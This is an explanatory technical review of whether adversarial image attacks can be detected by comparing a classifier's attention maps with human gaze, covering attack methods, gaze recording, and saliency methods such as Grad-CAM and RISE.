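# Detecting adversarial inputs by comparing a model's attention with human gaze

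## The proposal and the ideas behind it

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that labels what a picture shows. An attacker can often change the label by altering the picture so slightly that a person sees nothing wrong. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. One proposal for detecting such pictures is to compare two heatmaps of the same image. A human attention map records where people look when they judge the image, and a model attention map marks the regions that most affect the classifier's output. A large mismatch would suggest tampering. Several studies have measured parts of this idea indirectly, but no published work appears to have built a detector on human gaze and tested it against an attacker who knows how the detector works.

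In *Visual Explanation of Black-Box Model*, Muddamsetty, Jahromi and colleagues (2021) took a photograph of a flamingo and added faint noise computed to mislead a standard classifier. The classifier labelled the image "American egret", another long-legged wading bird, at the lowest of three noise levels and "nematode", a worm, at the two higher levels. The team considered all three levels too weak for the human eye to notice.

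A person who has to name the animal will look at the bird, with or without the noise. It is less obvious which part of the picture the label "nematode" depends on. If it depends on a patch of background, the two maps will disagree and the comparison can detect the attack. But the label "American egret" may well depend on the flamingo's neck and legs, in which case the maps will agree and the attack will go undetected.

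### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a "hardly perceptible" change could make a network misclassify an image. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's error. The same change could mislead a second network trained on different images, so an attacker does not always need access to the target system.

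A perturbation is the change that an attacker adds to an input. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) explains that an adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake, which is different from an input on which a model and a human disagree. The paper also explains that the perturbation is usually imperceptible but doesn't have to be. In practice, researchers treat the label that people gave the clean image as correct, and assume that it stays correct after a small perturbation.

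Under the most common definition of a "small" change, no pixel value may move by more than ε from its original value in any of the three colour channels. In symbols, ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the clean image and x′ the altered one. Some papers give ε in steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, others as a fraction of that scale. The flamingo study used levels of 0.007, 0.05 and 0.1, or roughly 2, 13 and 25 steps if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The highest level may be visible, since Elsayed and colleagues chose 32 steps for their own experiment because people could notice it on a screen. Software cannot settle whether people would notice a change, because Fazlija (2025) found that automated vision systems do not align with human perception.

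The flamingo noise came from a recipe that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here y is the correct label, θ is the network's parameters, and J is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓ J shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and the method changes every value by ε in the direction that increases it. Each change is tiny, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the effects add up in a network that behaves almost linearly. The attacker needs only one pass of backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients during training. One of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked misclassified 89.4 percent of the resulting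 images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Stronger attacks mostly repeat the step many times with smaller changes, and some try to make the network output a label the attacker chose.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which the changes are so large that the objects turn into coloured noise, yet the model keeps its original, correct label with full confidence. A gaze check does not apply to such images, because it depends on the picture still looking ordinary to a person. The discussion below covers small perturbations that change the label.

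### Detecting an attack and resisting one

A detector is a rule that accepts an input or flags it as adversarial, leaving the classifier unchanged. The alternative is to make the classifier robust, so that it returns the right label despite the perturbation. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples as well as clean ones. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, object to the resources that retraining requires and the trouble of altering a model that already works, so they prefer detection. Detection also seems easier than robust classification, because a detector can flag an altered image of a flamingo without identifying the bird.

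Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector for perturbations of size ε can be turned into a robust classifier for perturbations of size ε/2. Suppose that the detector accepts clean images, and that whenever it accepts an image within ε of a clean one, the classifier labels that image correctly. To classify an attacked image z that lies within ε/2 of a clean image x, one searches the images within ε/2 of z until the detector accepts one, then returns the classifier's label for it. The search always succeeds because x is among the candidates. The accepted image lies within ε of x, since both are within ε/2 of z, so its label is correct.

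That search would take too long to run, so the result does not give a usable classifier, but it does help check claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the reported results of 12 implied a classifier, however slow, far more robust than any that exists. More likely, the detectors were weaker than reported. The proof applies however a detector works, so it covers one that uses a prediction of human gaze. Near-perfect results from such a detector would raise the same suspicion.

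### The proposal

McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) propose the idea in *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications*. They consider an analyst who examines imagery with the help of a classifier. The analyst generally cannot see that an image is adversarial, but can see an explanation map, which overlays the model's attention on the image. Adversarial images do not fool people in the way they fool networks, so the team suggests adding a model of human attention, which predicts where people will look. Developers can train it on eye-tracking data or on the parts of an image that volunteers highlight as critical to their decision. The team writes that disagreement between the human attention model and the classifier's explanation "may indicate manipulated images, low salient classes or faulty models".

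Only one of these causes is an attack. "Low salient classes" presumably means classes whose defining feature does not attract people's gaze, such as a small tool on a crowded bench. A faulty model's attention may differ from human gaze on every image. For example, if a classifier has learned to recognise wading birds by the water behind them, its attention map will highlight the water whether or not anyone has altered the photograph. A mismatch is therefore a reason for the analyst to look again, but the analyst still has to find out which of the causes produced it.

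The paper is a two-page position paper. It describes a prototype in which users sort cards, each with an image and some data about it, into "poisoned" and "benign" while they look at heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a common method for computing a model attention map. A second model learns from the sorting. The paper reports no detection rates, no false positive rates (the share of clean images that a detector wrongly flags) and no comparison with other detectors. The team acknowledges that an attacker can distort explanation maps and can also attack deep models of human attention. They leave open whether the combination could be made to work.

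### What has to be true for it to work

Between the observation that two maps differ and the conclusion that somebody has attacked the image lie five assumptions.

1. People look at the evidence that matters. When somebody names the animal in a photograph, their eyes should rest on the parts that identify it. Where they do not, a perfectly sound classifier will disagree with the human map, and the detector will raise false alarms.

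2. The model attention map shows what the classifier used. Every such map is an estimate, and different methods can give different maps for the same output. McCoppin and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers changed the map while the classifier's prediction stayed as it was, so the tie between the two is looser than the heatmaps make it look.

3. An attack moves the map. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* has a case in favour: *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) describes a photograph of a Jeep that a network labelled as an ambulance after an attack, and the explanation had shifted towards regions that support the false label, such as a red cross. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) has cases against. A bee eater became a lorikeet and a collie became a Shetland sheepdog, while the heatmaps stayed on parts of the animal and looked convincing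 to the people who had to judge them. The two kinds of case are compatible. Much may depend on how far the false label is from the true one, and on whether the picture contains anything else that could support it.

4. Ordinary mistakes do not move the map in the same way. This sits awkwardly with a premise common among those who build detectors from model attention maps. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, assume that a model with a wrong output "shows wrong saliency as well", saliency being their word for the significance of each pixel to the output. If that were true of all wrong outputs, a misplaced map would reveal an error and could not reveal an attack.

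5. The attacker cannot prevent the movement. An adaptive attacker, one who knows the detector and aims to fool it together with the classifier, has every reason to look for a perturbation that changes the label and keeps the map on the bird. McCoppin and colleagues print a pair of adversarial images that makes the point: the explanation of one reveals the attacker's target class, and the explanation of the other hides it.

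A check needs all five assumptions to hold to work as a security measure. But it could still be useful to an analyst as a general alarm for unreliable outputs, even if ordinary mistakes set it off as often as attacks do.

### Why use human gaze at all

The human attention map is a substitute for the model's attention map of the clean photograph, which the defender cannot compute. A defender who had the clean photograph could compare the model's attention maps before and after the change to see whether its attention had moved, and would not need the human map. But the defender has only the image that arrived, and if it is adversarial, the attacker has the original.

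How good a substitute it makes can be put in one line. Write M for the model attention map, H for the human attention map and D for the distance between two maps. For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality,

D(M(x′), H(x′)) ≥ D(M(x′), M(x)) − D(M(x), H(x)) − D(H(x), H(x′))

The left side is the gaze deviation score, which measures how far the model's map departs from the human one on the image received. The first term on the right is how far the attack moved the model's map, which is what the defender wants to know. Two terms are subtracted from it, first the ordinary disagreement between the model and people on the clean image, and then the amount by which the perturbation changed human gaze. If gaze does not change, the last term is zero. The disagreement on the clean image remains, so an attack is sure to stand out only if it moves the map by clearly more than the model and people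 already disagree.

Gaze probably changes very little. The eye resolves fine detail only in the central five degrees or so of the visual field, and its resolution falls steadily towards the edge. As Elsayed and colleagues point out, a perturbation that demands sharp vision in the periphery is undetectable there and cannot affect perception. It is therefore unlikely to attract the next fixation, the short period in which the eye rests on one place. The viewer still sees the bird, and a change of two steps in 255 leaves its outline and colours nearly intact. Muddamsetty and colleagues relied on this assumption in their study. They recorded the gaze of five people on the clean photographs and used those recordings as the reference for the attacked versions too.

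The argument applies to human gaze but not to software that predicts it. Few systems could put a person with an eye tracker in front of every image, so a working check would probably rely on a gaze prediction model, which is itself a neural network. *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models* (2019) describes perturbations that completely change the predicted map but are too subtle for an observer to notice. *Follow My Eyes* (2026) deals with backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a trigger in the input. In a test on a model that predicts the path of a person's eyes as they answer a question about an image, neither of the two strongest repair methods removed the backdoor while leaving the model usable. A defender who uses a predicted map therefore has to protect H as well as M.

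### How people respond to adversarial images

The evidence that people are steady under small perturbations is mostly about the labels they give. In a brain-scanning experiment reported in *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (Han and colleagues, 2019), people categorised clean images, images altered by two strong attacks, and images with random noise. Accuracy was 97.5 percent on the clean images, 97.7 and 96.6 percent under the two attacks, and 99.2 percent with random noise, and the differences were not significant. Average response times were all between 0.66 and 0.68 seconds. For some of the attacked images, however, brain activity resembled the network's internal representations in a way that it did not for clean images or random noise, and the team suggests that some later stage of human vision corrects for the perturbation. It is reasonable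 to infer from the labels and response times that gaze is equally steady, but they do not measure eye movements.

Adversarial perturbations mislead people more when people have very little time to look. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people an image for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns, and asked which of two classes the image belonged to, such as cat or dog. The perturbations were large (ε = 32), and the team computed them against ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blurring of the retina. On the cat and dog images, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate with the perturbation than without it. To check whether the perturbation merely degraded the image, the team also tested it upside down, and 22 of the 35 were less accurate with the original than with the flipped version. When neither answer was correct, people chose the attacker's class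 more often than chance would predict. With unlimited time, the images generally did not fool people.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, ran a version of the cat and dog task without a time limit, again at ε = 32, and found an error rate of 13.5 percent against 8.9 percent for the flipped control. They acknowledge that the perturbation may simply have covered up useful parts of the animal. Their main experiments avoid this problem by showing people two altered versions of one picture, with no time limit, and asking which looked more like a given class. Nearly 400 people took part in each experiment. The class could be unrelated to the picture, as when people were asked which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. Even at ε = 2, people were slightly more likely to choose the version altered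 towards the named class. In the omelette type of task they chose it 52 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A network that the attack had not been designed for chose it 85.3 percent of the time.

This is mostly reassuring for the gaze check. It took hundreds of participants and a forced choice to reveal the bias, so it is unlikely to draw people's gaze away from an object such as a flamingo. People also made few errors when asked what a single image showed, even at ε = 16. But the bias grows with ε, so tests of a gaze check at the larger budgets should also record gaze on the attacked images instead of reusing gaze recorded on the clean ones.

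Another question is whether people can tell how a machine will label an adversarial image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked participants to guess the machine's label. Many of the images were synthetic patterns that resemble no object. When the alternative was a random label, people picked the machine's label 74 percent of the time, and when there were 48 labels to choose from, 88 percent of participants did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and questioned the result. Doing better than chance with 48 labels required only two matches in 48 trials, and the average participant agreed with the machine on about 10 percent of the images. When they replaced the random alternatives with labels that shared some visible feature with the pattern, agreement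 dropped to 28.5 percent, where chance was 25. This suggests that people are mostly making educated guesses from colour and shape.

One result from that dispute suggests that comparing attention with gaze could miss some attacks. Zhou and Firestone also used photographs in which the attacker had confined the perturbation to a small patch near the border, about 2 percent of the pixels. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that people matched the machine's label for 73 percent of these, against 50 percent by chance, and the creators of the attack had noted that the patches sometimes look like miniature versions of the target class. People may look at a patch they can recognize. If they do, and the classifier's output depends on the same patch, the gaze and attention maps will agree and the gaze deviation score will be low even though the image is adversarial.

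## Getting a record of where people look

A gaze check needs a human attention map for every image it is applied to. An eye tracker can record this map while an operator looks at the image. A defender can also use maps that researchers collected in advance from eye tracking or mouse clicks, or run a gaze prediction model on each new image.

Gaze recordings made in advance cover only the images that were shown to viewers. For those images, the defender would already have the clean original and would not need gaze. Such recordings are therefore useful for training gaze prediction models and for testing the detection method in a laboratory, but a working system has to use either live or predicted gaze.

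Recording live gaze takes a person's time, so it suits a radiologist or an image analyst, who would look at the picture anyway, but not a roadside camera or an upload filter that processes thousands of images with nobody watching. The system would also have to record gaze before it shows the operator the classifier's label or heatmap, because either could steer the operator's eyes towards the region the classifier used. A predicted gaze map requires no person and causes little delay, but an attacker can tamper with the prediction.

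### From eye movements to a map

Two published datasets illustrate the procedure. For *Invariance Analysis of Saliency Models versus Human Gaze During Scene Free Viewing* (2018), Che, Borji and colleagues recorded people's gaze as they looked at pictures without a task (free viewing). For *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (2021), Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues recorded the gaze of five radiologists as they read chest X-rays.

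1. Calibration. The tracker films the eye, and its software has to work out which positions of the pupil and cornea correspond to which points on the screen. The radiologists looked at 13 targets in turn, and the software interpolated between them. In the main phase the team accepted a calibration only if the average error was below 0.6 degrees of visual angle and the largest error below 1.5 degrees. They repeated it every 25 X-rays and after every break.

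2. Instruction. Che and colleagues gave their viewers nothing to do but look. The radiologists dictated a report, as they would in a clinic.

3. Viewing time. The free viewers saw each picture for four seconds, because earlier research had found that the map is accurate enough by then. A grey screen followed for one second to reset their gaze. The radiologists took as long as the report required.

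4. Fixations. Software divides the stream of eye positions into fixations, blinks and saccades, the fast jumps between fixations. For the X-rays the tracker took 1,000 samples a second and used a speed of 35 degrees per second as one threshold for a saccade. The team discarded recordings in which a blink lasted more than three seconds or blinks took up more than 15 percent of the data.

5. Smoothing. A fixation is a single point, but the eye sees a small area sharply and the tracker is slightly inaccurate. Researchers therefore replace each point with a Gaussian, a round blur that fades with distance, whose standard deviation is usually one degree of visual angle.

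6. Pooling. Averaging the maps of several people reduces the influence of any one viewer. Ten people saw each picture in the free-viewing study.

For one viewer, steps 4 and 5 amount to

H(p) = Σᵢ dᵢ · exp(−‖p − fᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where p is a place in the image, fᵢ is the position of the i-th fixation, dᵢ is how long it lasted and σ is the width of the blur. The REFLACX team weighted fixations by duration in this way.

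The blur limits what a comparison can detect. In the free-viewing study, one degree was 57 pixels on a screen 1,080 pixels high. Two equally strong Gaussians merge into one peak when their centres are less than 2σ apart, which here is about a tenth of the picture's height. If an attack moved the classifier's attention from a flamingo's beak to its neck, the human map might be too coarse to reveal the change.

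### The task changes the map

People look at different things depending on what they want to know. *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding* compares several tasks on the same kind of scene. When people viewed freely or described the scene, they looked more often at objects critical to understanding it than at irrelevant ones. When they searched for an object, they looked at it most often. A 2026 review, *Through the Looking Glass*, also warns that tasks "radically reshape scanpaths", the order in which the eyes visit parts of a scene.

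Viewers should be given the same task as the classifier. In free viewing, where people have no set task, faces, people and text attract their eyes. If a photo shows a keeper next to a flamingo, a free viewer will probably look at the keeper's face, and a classifier that correctly ignores the keeper will appear to attend to the wrong place. A viewer who has to name the bird gives a better reference.

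Clicks can capture the task more directly. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) describes ClickMe, an online game that uses photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. The player sees a photograph and its category, and paints over the parts most informative for recognising that category. A network tries to name the object from the painted parts alone, and the round ends when it succeeds or after seven seconds. The game drew 1,235 participants and produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, or about 2.4 per image. The maps have since served as the human reference in research on adversarial attacks, including *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023).

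A player might learn to mark what helps the network instead of what helps a person. The ClickMe team checked for this among the 200 most active players. Their network partners recognised 53.64 percent of images in the first half of their rounds and 53.61 percent in the second, so the players had not learned to exploit the network.

The team also tested whether the marked parts were enough for recognition. They flashed partly hidden pictures at 120 people and asked whether each showed an animal. One group saw the parts that ClickMe players had marked, and reached its best accuracy with 6 percent of the pixels visible. The other group saw parts chosen from Salicon, a collection that records mouse movements during free viewing, and reached its best accuracy only when the whole picture was visible. Task-driven maps thus contain more of the evidence for the label, and the check needs a human reference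 that contains this evidence.

But people choose their clicks deliberately, and they already know the answer. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) reports that click maps from Clicktionary, the two-player game from which ClickMe developed, were "at best weakly associated" with maps of human salience. A detector tuned on clicks would need a new threshold and a new test before anyone used it with an eye tracker.

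### What gaze does not record

An eye tracker measures where the eyes point, called overt attention, but people also take in information from places they do not fixate. In the animal experiment, each picture appeared for 400 milliseconds, time for little more than one fixation, and its visible parts were in the centre so that nobody had to move their eyes. People could still recognise it. For an easy photograph, then, the few recorded fixations may not mark all the evidence the viewer used, and later fixations may come after the viewer has identified the object.

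People also look at places that do not support their final answer. A radiologist inspects healthy parts of the lung to rule out disease, whereas a classifier's saliency map should highlight the abnormality, because changes there affect its output most. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, expected gaze and saliency maps to differ for this reason. A detector that flags every difference would raise false alarms when the classifier's map leaves out healthy areas that the radiologist checked.

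### How far viewers agree

Viewers also differ from each other. In the master's thesis *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Convolutional Neural Networks by Integrating Human Viewing Strategies* (Rochester Institute of Technology), Velychko (2025) recorded where people looked as they learned to classify unfamiliar artificial objects called Greebles. Participants' viewing patterns on the same images differed significantly, and Velychko concluded that they did not all use the same strategy.

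Linka and de Haas (2020), in *OSIEshort*, tested 103 people twice and confirmed large, consistent differences in the kinds of things they tend to look at. *Individual gaze predicts individual scene descriptions* cites twin studies which suggest that these tendencies are partly heritable. A developer using live gaze could partly correct for them. Linka and de Haas found that 40 to 100 images are enough to estimate a person's tendencies, so a system might measure each operator's habits once and allow for them afterwards.

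Pooling gaze data hides much of its variation. *Detection, Inspection, Return* sorts fixations on objects into those three classes and reports that pooled maps within a class shared 86 to 94 percent of their variance across observers. A laboratory can pool gaze data, but live gaze usually comes from one operator.

Agreement between people also indicates how closely a model's attention map could possibly match theirs. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, repeatedly split the ClickMe players into two random halves and compared the halves' maps. The average rank correlation was 0.66, on a scale where 1 means the maps rank every place in the same order. The team treated that value as 100 percent and scored 84 networks against it. The best network reached 38 percent, a correlation of about 0.25. The most accurate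 classifier in the comparison reached 22 percent.

The correlation of 0.66 between the two halves of the players is a benchmark that a model could in principle exceed. Suppose that each half's map is a shared human map plus independent noise of the same size. The shared map then correlates with each half at √0.66, or about 0.81, so a model that had learned it would match one half of the players better than the other half does. On clean, correctly labelled photographs, the networks score far below both figures. Their ordinary disagreement with people is therefore large, and an attack has to exceed it to stand out.

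A high score can also be misleading, because people tend to look at the middle of a picture. Fel and colleagues compared each ClickMe map with the average of all the maps, which is the same whatever the picture shows. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this average.

The effect is stronger in chest X-rays, which all have the same layout. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues compared each radiologist's gaze map with the average of the other four, using 91 X-rays that all five had read, and found a correlation of 0.632. A plain outline of the lung region had a correlation of 0.637, so on this measure it predicted a radiologist's gaze as well as the other radiologists did.

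The team then used a measure that corrects for where people usually look in such images. It gives the chance that a map assigns a higher value to a place where people looked in this image than to a place where they usually look, so guessing scores 0.5. The radiologists agreed very little by this measure, scoring 0.558 against each other and only 0.532 on X-rays that most of them considered normal. The best maps from Grad-CAM scored 0.529. On a second corrected measure, Grad-CAM equalled the radiologists, but both scored only about 0.03, where random maps score 0.

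People agree more on where to look in ordinary scenes. Che and colleagues report agreement of 0.73 between observers on undistorted pictures, using the same type of measure, although the two studies did not calculate it identically. This is a problem for the gaze check because radiology is one of the few fields in which an expert looks at every image, yet the experts' gaze provides little information about the particular image beyond what a standard chest map already contains.

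### Blurred and noisy images

Many benign images are of poor quality, and a detector should not flag them for that reason. Che and colleagues took 100 pictures and made 18 distorted versions of each, for a total of 1,900 images including the originals. The distortions included noise, motion blur, JPEG compression, reduced contrast, rotation, shearing and cropping. When a distortion moved parts of the picture, the team mapped the recorded gaze positions back to the original picture before comparing them.

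Random noise had little effect on where people looked, even though it was much heavier than a typical adversarial perturbation. Its standard deviation was about 80 steps out of 255 at the lower level and 114 at the higher, before the software cut off values outside the permitted range. The result supports the assumption that a change of a few steps doesn't shift people's gaze, although random noise is not designed to mislead anyone. When a picture had one dominant object in a complex background, however, strong noise drew people's eyes away from the object.

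Motion blur changed where people looked more than noise or compression did. Rotating the image by 135 degrees, cutting a band from its top and shearing it strongly had some of the largest effects, while mirroring it had little effect. When contrast was strongly reduced, people looked towards the centre.

A live recording captures these shifts because the operator sees the same blurred image as the classifier, whereas a map recorded on the sharp original could make a harmless blurred copy look like an attack. Blur also reduced agreement between viewers, from 0.73 to about 0.65 on the corrected measure. A detector that uses one threshold for all images might therefore raise more false alarms on blurred ones, even with live gaze. A developer would have to measure the false positive rate separately for each level of image quality.

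### Radiology gaze data

Chest radiology has some of the best public records of expert gaze. The EGD dataset contains 1,083 readings by one radiologist. REFLACX has 3,032 recordings of five radiologists reading 2,616 X-rays, and *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) describes a radiology model trained on it. But only the 109 images in REFLACX's two preliminary phases were read by all five radiologists. In the main phase, each radiologist read a separate set of about 500 images, so most images have a gaze map from only one person.

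The recordings were also laborious to make. Calibration took place every 45 to 60 minutes and sometimes needed more than five retries. Bifocal glasses often made calibration harder. A second person sat in the room to monitor data quality, and the radiologists, who had to keep their heads within a small area, said they tired faster than usual. A hospital that wanted a live gaze check would have to automate the second person's work and persuade its radiologists to accept the repeated calibration, restricted head movement and extra fatigue.

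The other limitation is that a radiologist dictating a full report looks for many findings at once, and the recording doesn't show which fixation belongs to which finding. In *GazeSearch*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues call this a free-view format, although the radiologists did have a task. They note that the fixations often cover more than 80 percent of the lung area, even when the abnormality is much smaller. A classifier's attention map for "pneumonia" will overlap with such a record if it highlights almost any part of the lungs, so an attack that moved the classifier's attention from one lung to the other could go unnoticed.

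A test in REFLACX gives an idea of how much information the recordings contain about individual images. It compared each radiologist's fixation map with ellipses that the same radiologist had drawn around the abnormalities, and the average correlation was 0.380. Replacing the fixation map with the average gaze over all X-rays lowered the correlation only to 0.326.

Recording a separate search for each of 14 standard findings would solve the problem, but Pham, Nguyen and colleagues consider this too costly and slow, so they filter the existing recordings. For each finding, they drop fixations made after the radiologist had finished mentioning it, then keep a short sequence in which the radiologist spends most of the time looking at the relevant part of the anatomy and ends there. This reduced the average coverage of the lungs from 91 to 44 percent. A classifier given the filtered gaze as an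 extra input performed as well as one given the full recording.

The filtered maps look cleaner than the evidence justifies. The method takes the relevant anatomy from bounding boxes in another dataset, so the maps partly reflect where a finding should be, rather than where the radiologist looked for it. It also needs the radiologist's report, which does not exist yet when a new image arrives. Pham, Wu and colleagues later considered whether radiologists follow a checklist, respond to whatever catches their eye, or scan briefly and then concentrate on one problem (*Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 2025). They could not rule out any of the three, so they prepared a different version of the data for each.

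### Predicting gaze on new images

A gaze prediction model can be used instead of recording people's gaze. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses one called DeepGaze III to choose a classifier's fixation point. Such models are often good at predicting free viewing, where people look at an image without a set task, but they are limited by their training data. In the study of scene understanding, people looked at the objects critical to the scene more often than at the places that an earlier DeepGaze model ranked highest.

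The greater security problem is that small perturbations can badly mislead these models. *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models* (Che and colleagues, 2019) tests 12 versions of five gaze prediction models. On clean images, the predicted maps correlated with human fixations at 0.70 to 0.81. When the attacker pushed the predicted map towards that of a different picture, the correlation fell to between 0.27 and 0.42. When the attacker pushed it away from the correct map, the correlation fell to between −0.16 and −0.47, so the models tended to predict gaze where people did not look. No pixel value changed by more than about 18 steps out of 255. In *Deep Saliency Prior for Reducing Visual Distraction* (2021), added noise similarly removes predicted attention from regions that had it before.

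Image changes that shift a model's predicted gaze shift human gaze less. *Guiding human gaze with convolutional neural networks* (2017) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which 23 people viewed images altered to change DeepGaze's predictions. DeepGaze usually predicted much stronger effects than the eye tracker recorded, and the gap was clearest where the meaning of the scene guided people's eyes. A flamingo in a photograph is probably such a case, so a perturbation could move the predicted gaze off the bird while people kept looking at it.

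In the 2019 attacks, a perturbation computed for one gaze prediction model had only a slight effect on another, even one with a similar design, so a defender might gain some protection by keeping the model secret. But an attacker who obtains the model, or a close enough copy, can try to use one perturbation to alter both the predicted human map and the classifier's output. A defender who uses predicted gaze instead of a person's actual gaze therefore loses the independence of the human reference.

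## Mapping what the model relies on and scoring the mismatch

An eye tracker records where a person looked, but software has to estimate which parts of an image a classifier's output depended on. The detector then compares this estimate with the human gaze map. The estimation method and the comparison formula both affect which images it flags.

### Grad-CAM

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks. Each layer slides small filters over the picture and produces feature maps, grids of numbers that show how strongly each filter responded at each place. The filters in the last convolutional layer respond to complex things such as parts of objects, and their feature maps still preserve position. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) turns these feature maps into a heatmap for a chosen class c.

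They start from yᶜ, the network's score for class c before it becomes a probability. Backpropagation shows how much yᶜ would change if any number in the feature map Aₖ changed slightly. Averaging these gradients over all Z positions in the grid gives the feature map a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with every negative value replaced by zero:

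Mᶜ(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Negative values mark places that count against class c and probably belong to something else in the picture. When the team kept these values, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class c object.

In VGG, an older standard network, the map is a 14-by-14 grid that software enlarges to the size of the picture. With so few cells, it is about as coarse as a blurred gaze map.

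### Drawing the map for the predicted class

Each class has its own map. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "cat" highlights only the cat. A detector has to use the map for the class that the classifier predicted, because the defender does not know the true class. In the attacked flamingo photograph, a map for "flamingo" would probably still highlight the bird, which is still there. The map for "nematode", the predicted class, is the one that could reveal what the attack exploited.

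That map may still highlight the bird. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) show a photograph of two birds that a standard network gave a 39 percent score for "person". Most of the evidence for "person" came from the bird on the left.

Chest X-rays complicate the choice because a network scores many findings at once. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues tried several ways of merging the Grad-CAM maps for 14 labels. A plain average matched the radiologists' gaze better than a map limited to the findings the network predicted were present (0.529 against 0.512 on the corrected measure), perhaps because radiologists also look for abnormalities that are absent. The average is a poor choice for attack detection, since an attack on one finding might change only one of the 14 maps.

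### Masking methods

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, needs no access to the network's internals. It hides parts of the picture with thousands of random masks and records the network's probability for the chosen class under each one. A pixel's importance is the average probability over the masks that left it visible. Each mask starts as a small grid of cells that are randomly on or off, which RISE enlarges with soft edges and shifts by a random amount. The masks cover larger, smoother areas because hiding pixels one by one could itself act like an adversarial perturbation.

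SIDU, the method that Muddamsetty and colleagues developed and used in the flamingo study, takes its masks from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It weights each mask by the product of two numbers. The first is high when the network's output for the masked picture is close to its output for the whole picture. The second is high when that output differs from the outputs for the other masks. The heatmap is the weighted average of the masks.

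SIDU compares the network's outputs for all classes together, so it cannot draw a map for a class the user chooses (Bayer, Münch and Arens, 2021, *A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data*). This matters little when one label has nearly all the probability, but when an attack splits the probability between two labels, such as "flamingo" and "nematode", the map will mix the evidence for both.

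Bayer and colleagues also timed the methods on a network that locates objects in street scenes. Grad-CAM took 0.1 seconds, SIDU took 8.5 seconds, and RISE took 32 seconds with 5,000 masks. They considered only Grad-CAM fast enough for real-time use.

### Attention weights in transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each as a token, a list of numbers. It adds a class token, from which it computes the label at the end. In every layer each token takes in information from the others, in proportions that the layer calculates as

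A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d)

The layer derives Q and K from the tokens, and both hold vectors of length d. The softmax function makes the entries in each row of A positive and makes them sum to 1. The class token's row assigns a weight to every patch, so it looks like a ready-made map of the model's attention.

These attention weights don't directly measure each patch's influence on the output. A weight determines how much of a patch's content the layer passes on, but the content comes from a third set of vectors, the values, and later layers transform it. If the content is close to zero, or if a later layer cancels it, a large weight has little or no effect on the label. Weights are also never negative, so they cannot distinguish a patch that supports the label from one that counts against it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, call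 reducing the mechanism to its attention scores "myopic".

A common refinement, attention rollout, multiplies the weights of all B layers together:

rollout = (I + Ā₁)(I + Ā₂) … (I + Ā_B)

Here Ā is a layer's attention matrix, averaged over the parallel units called heads, and I is the identity matrix, which accounts for the connections that carry a token past the layer unchanged. In tests on language models, *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) reports that rollout tracks the effect of blanking out parts of the input better than raw attention does. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) favours rollout as a close account of how information moves through the network. But the formula has no term for the class, so for a given image rollout produces the same map for "flamingo" and "nematode".

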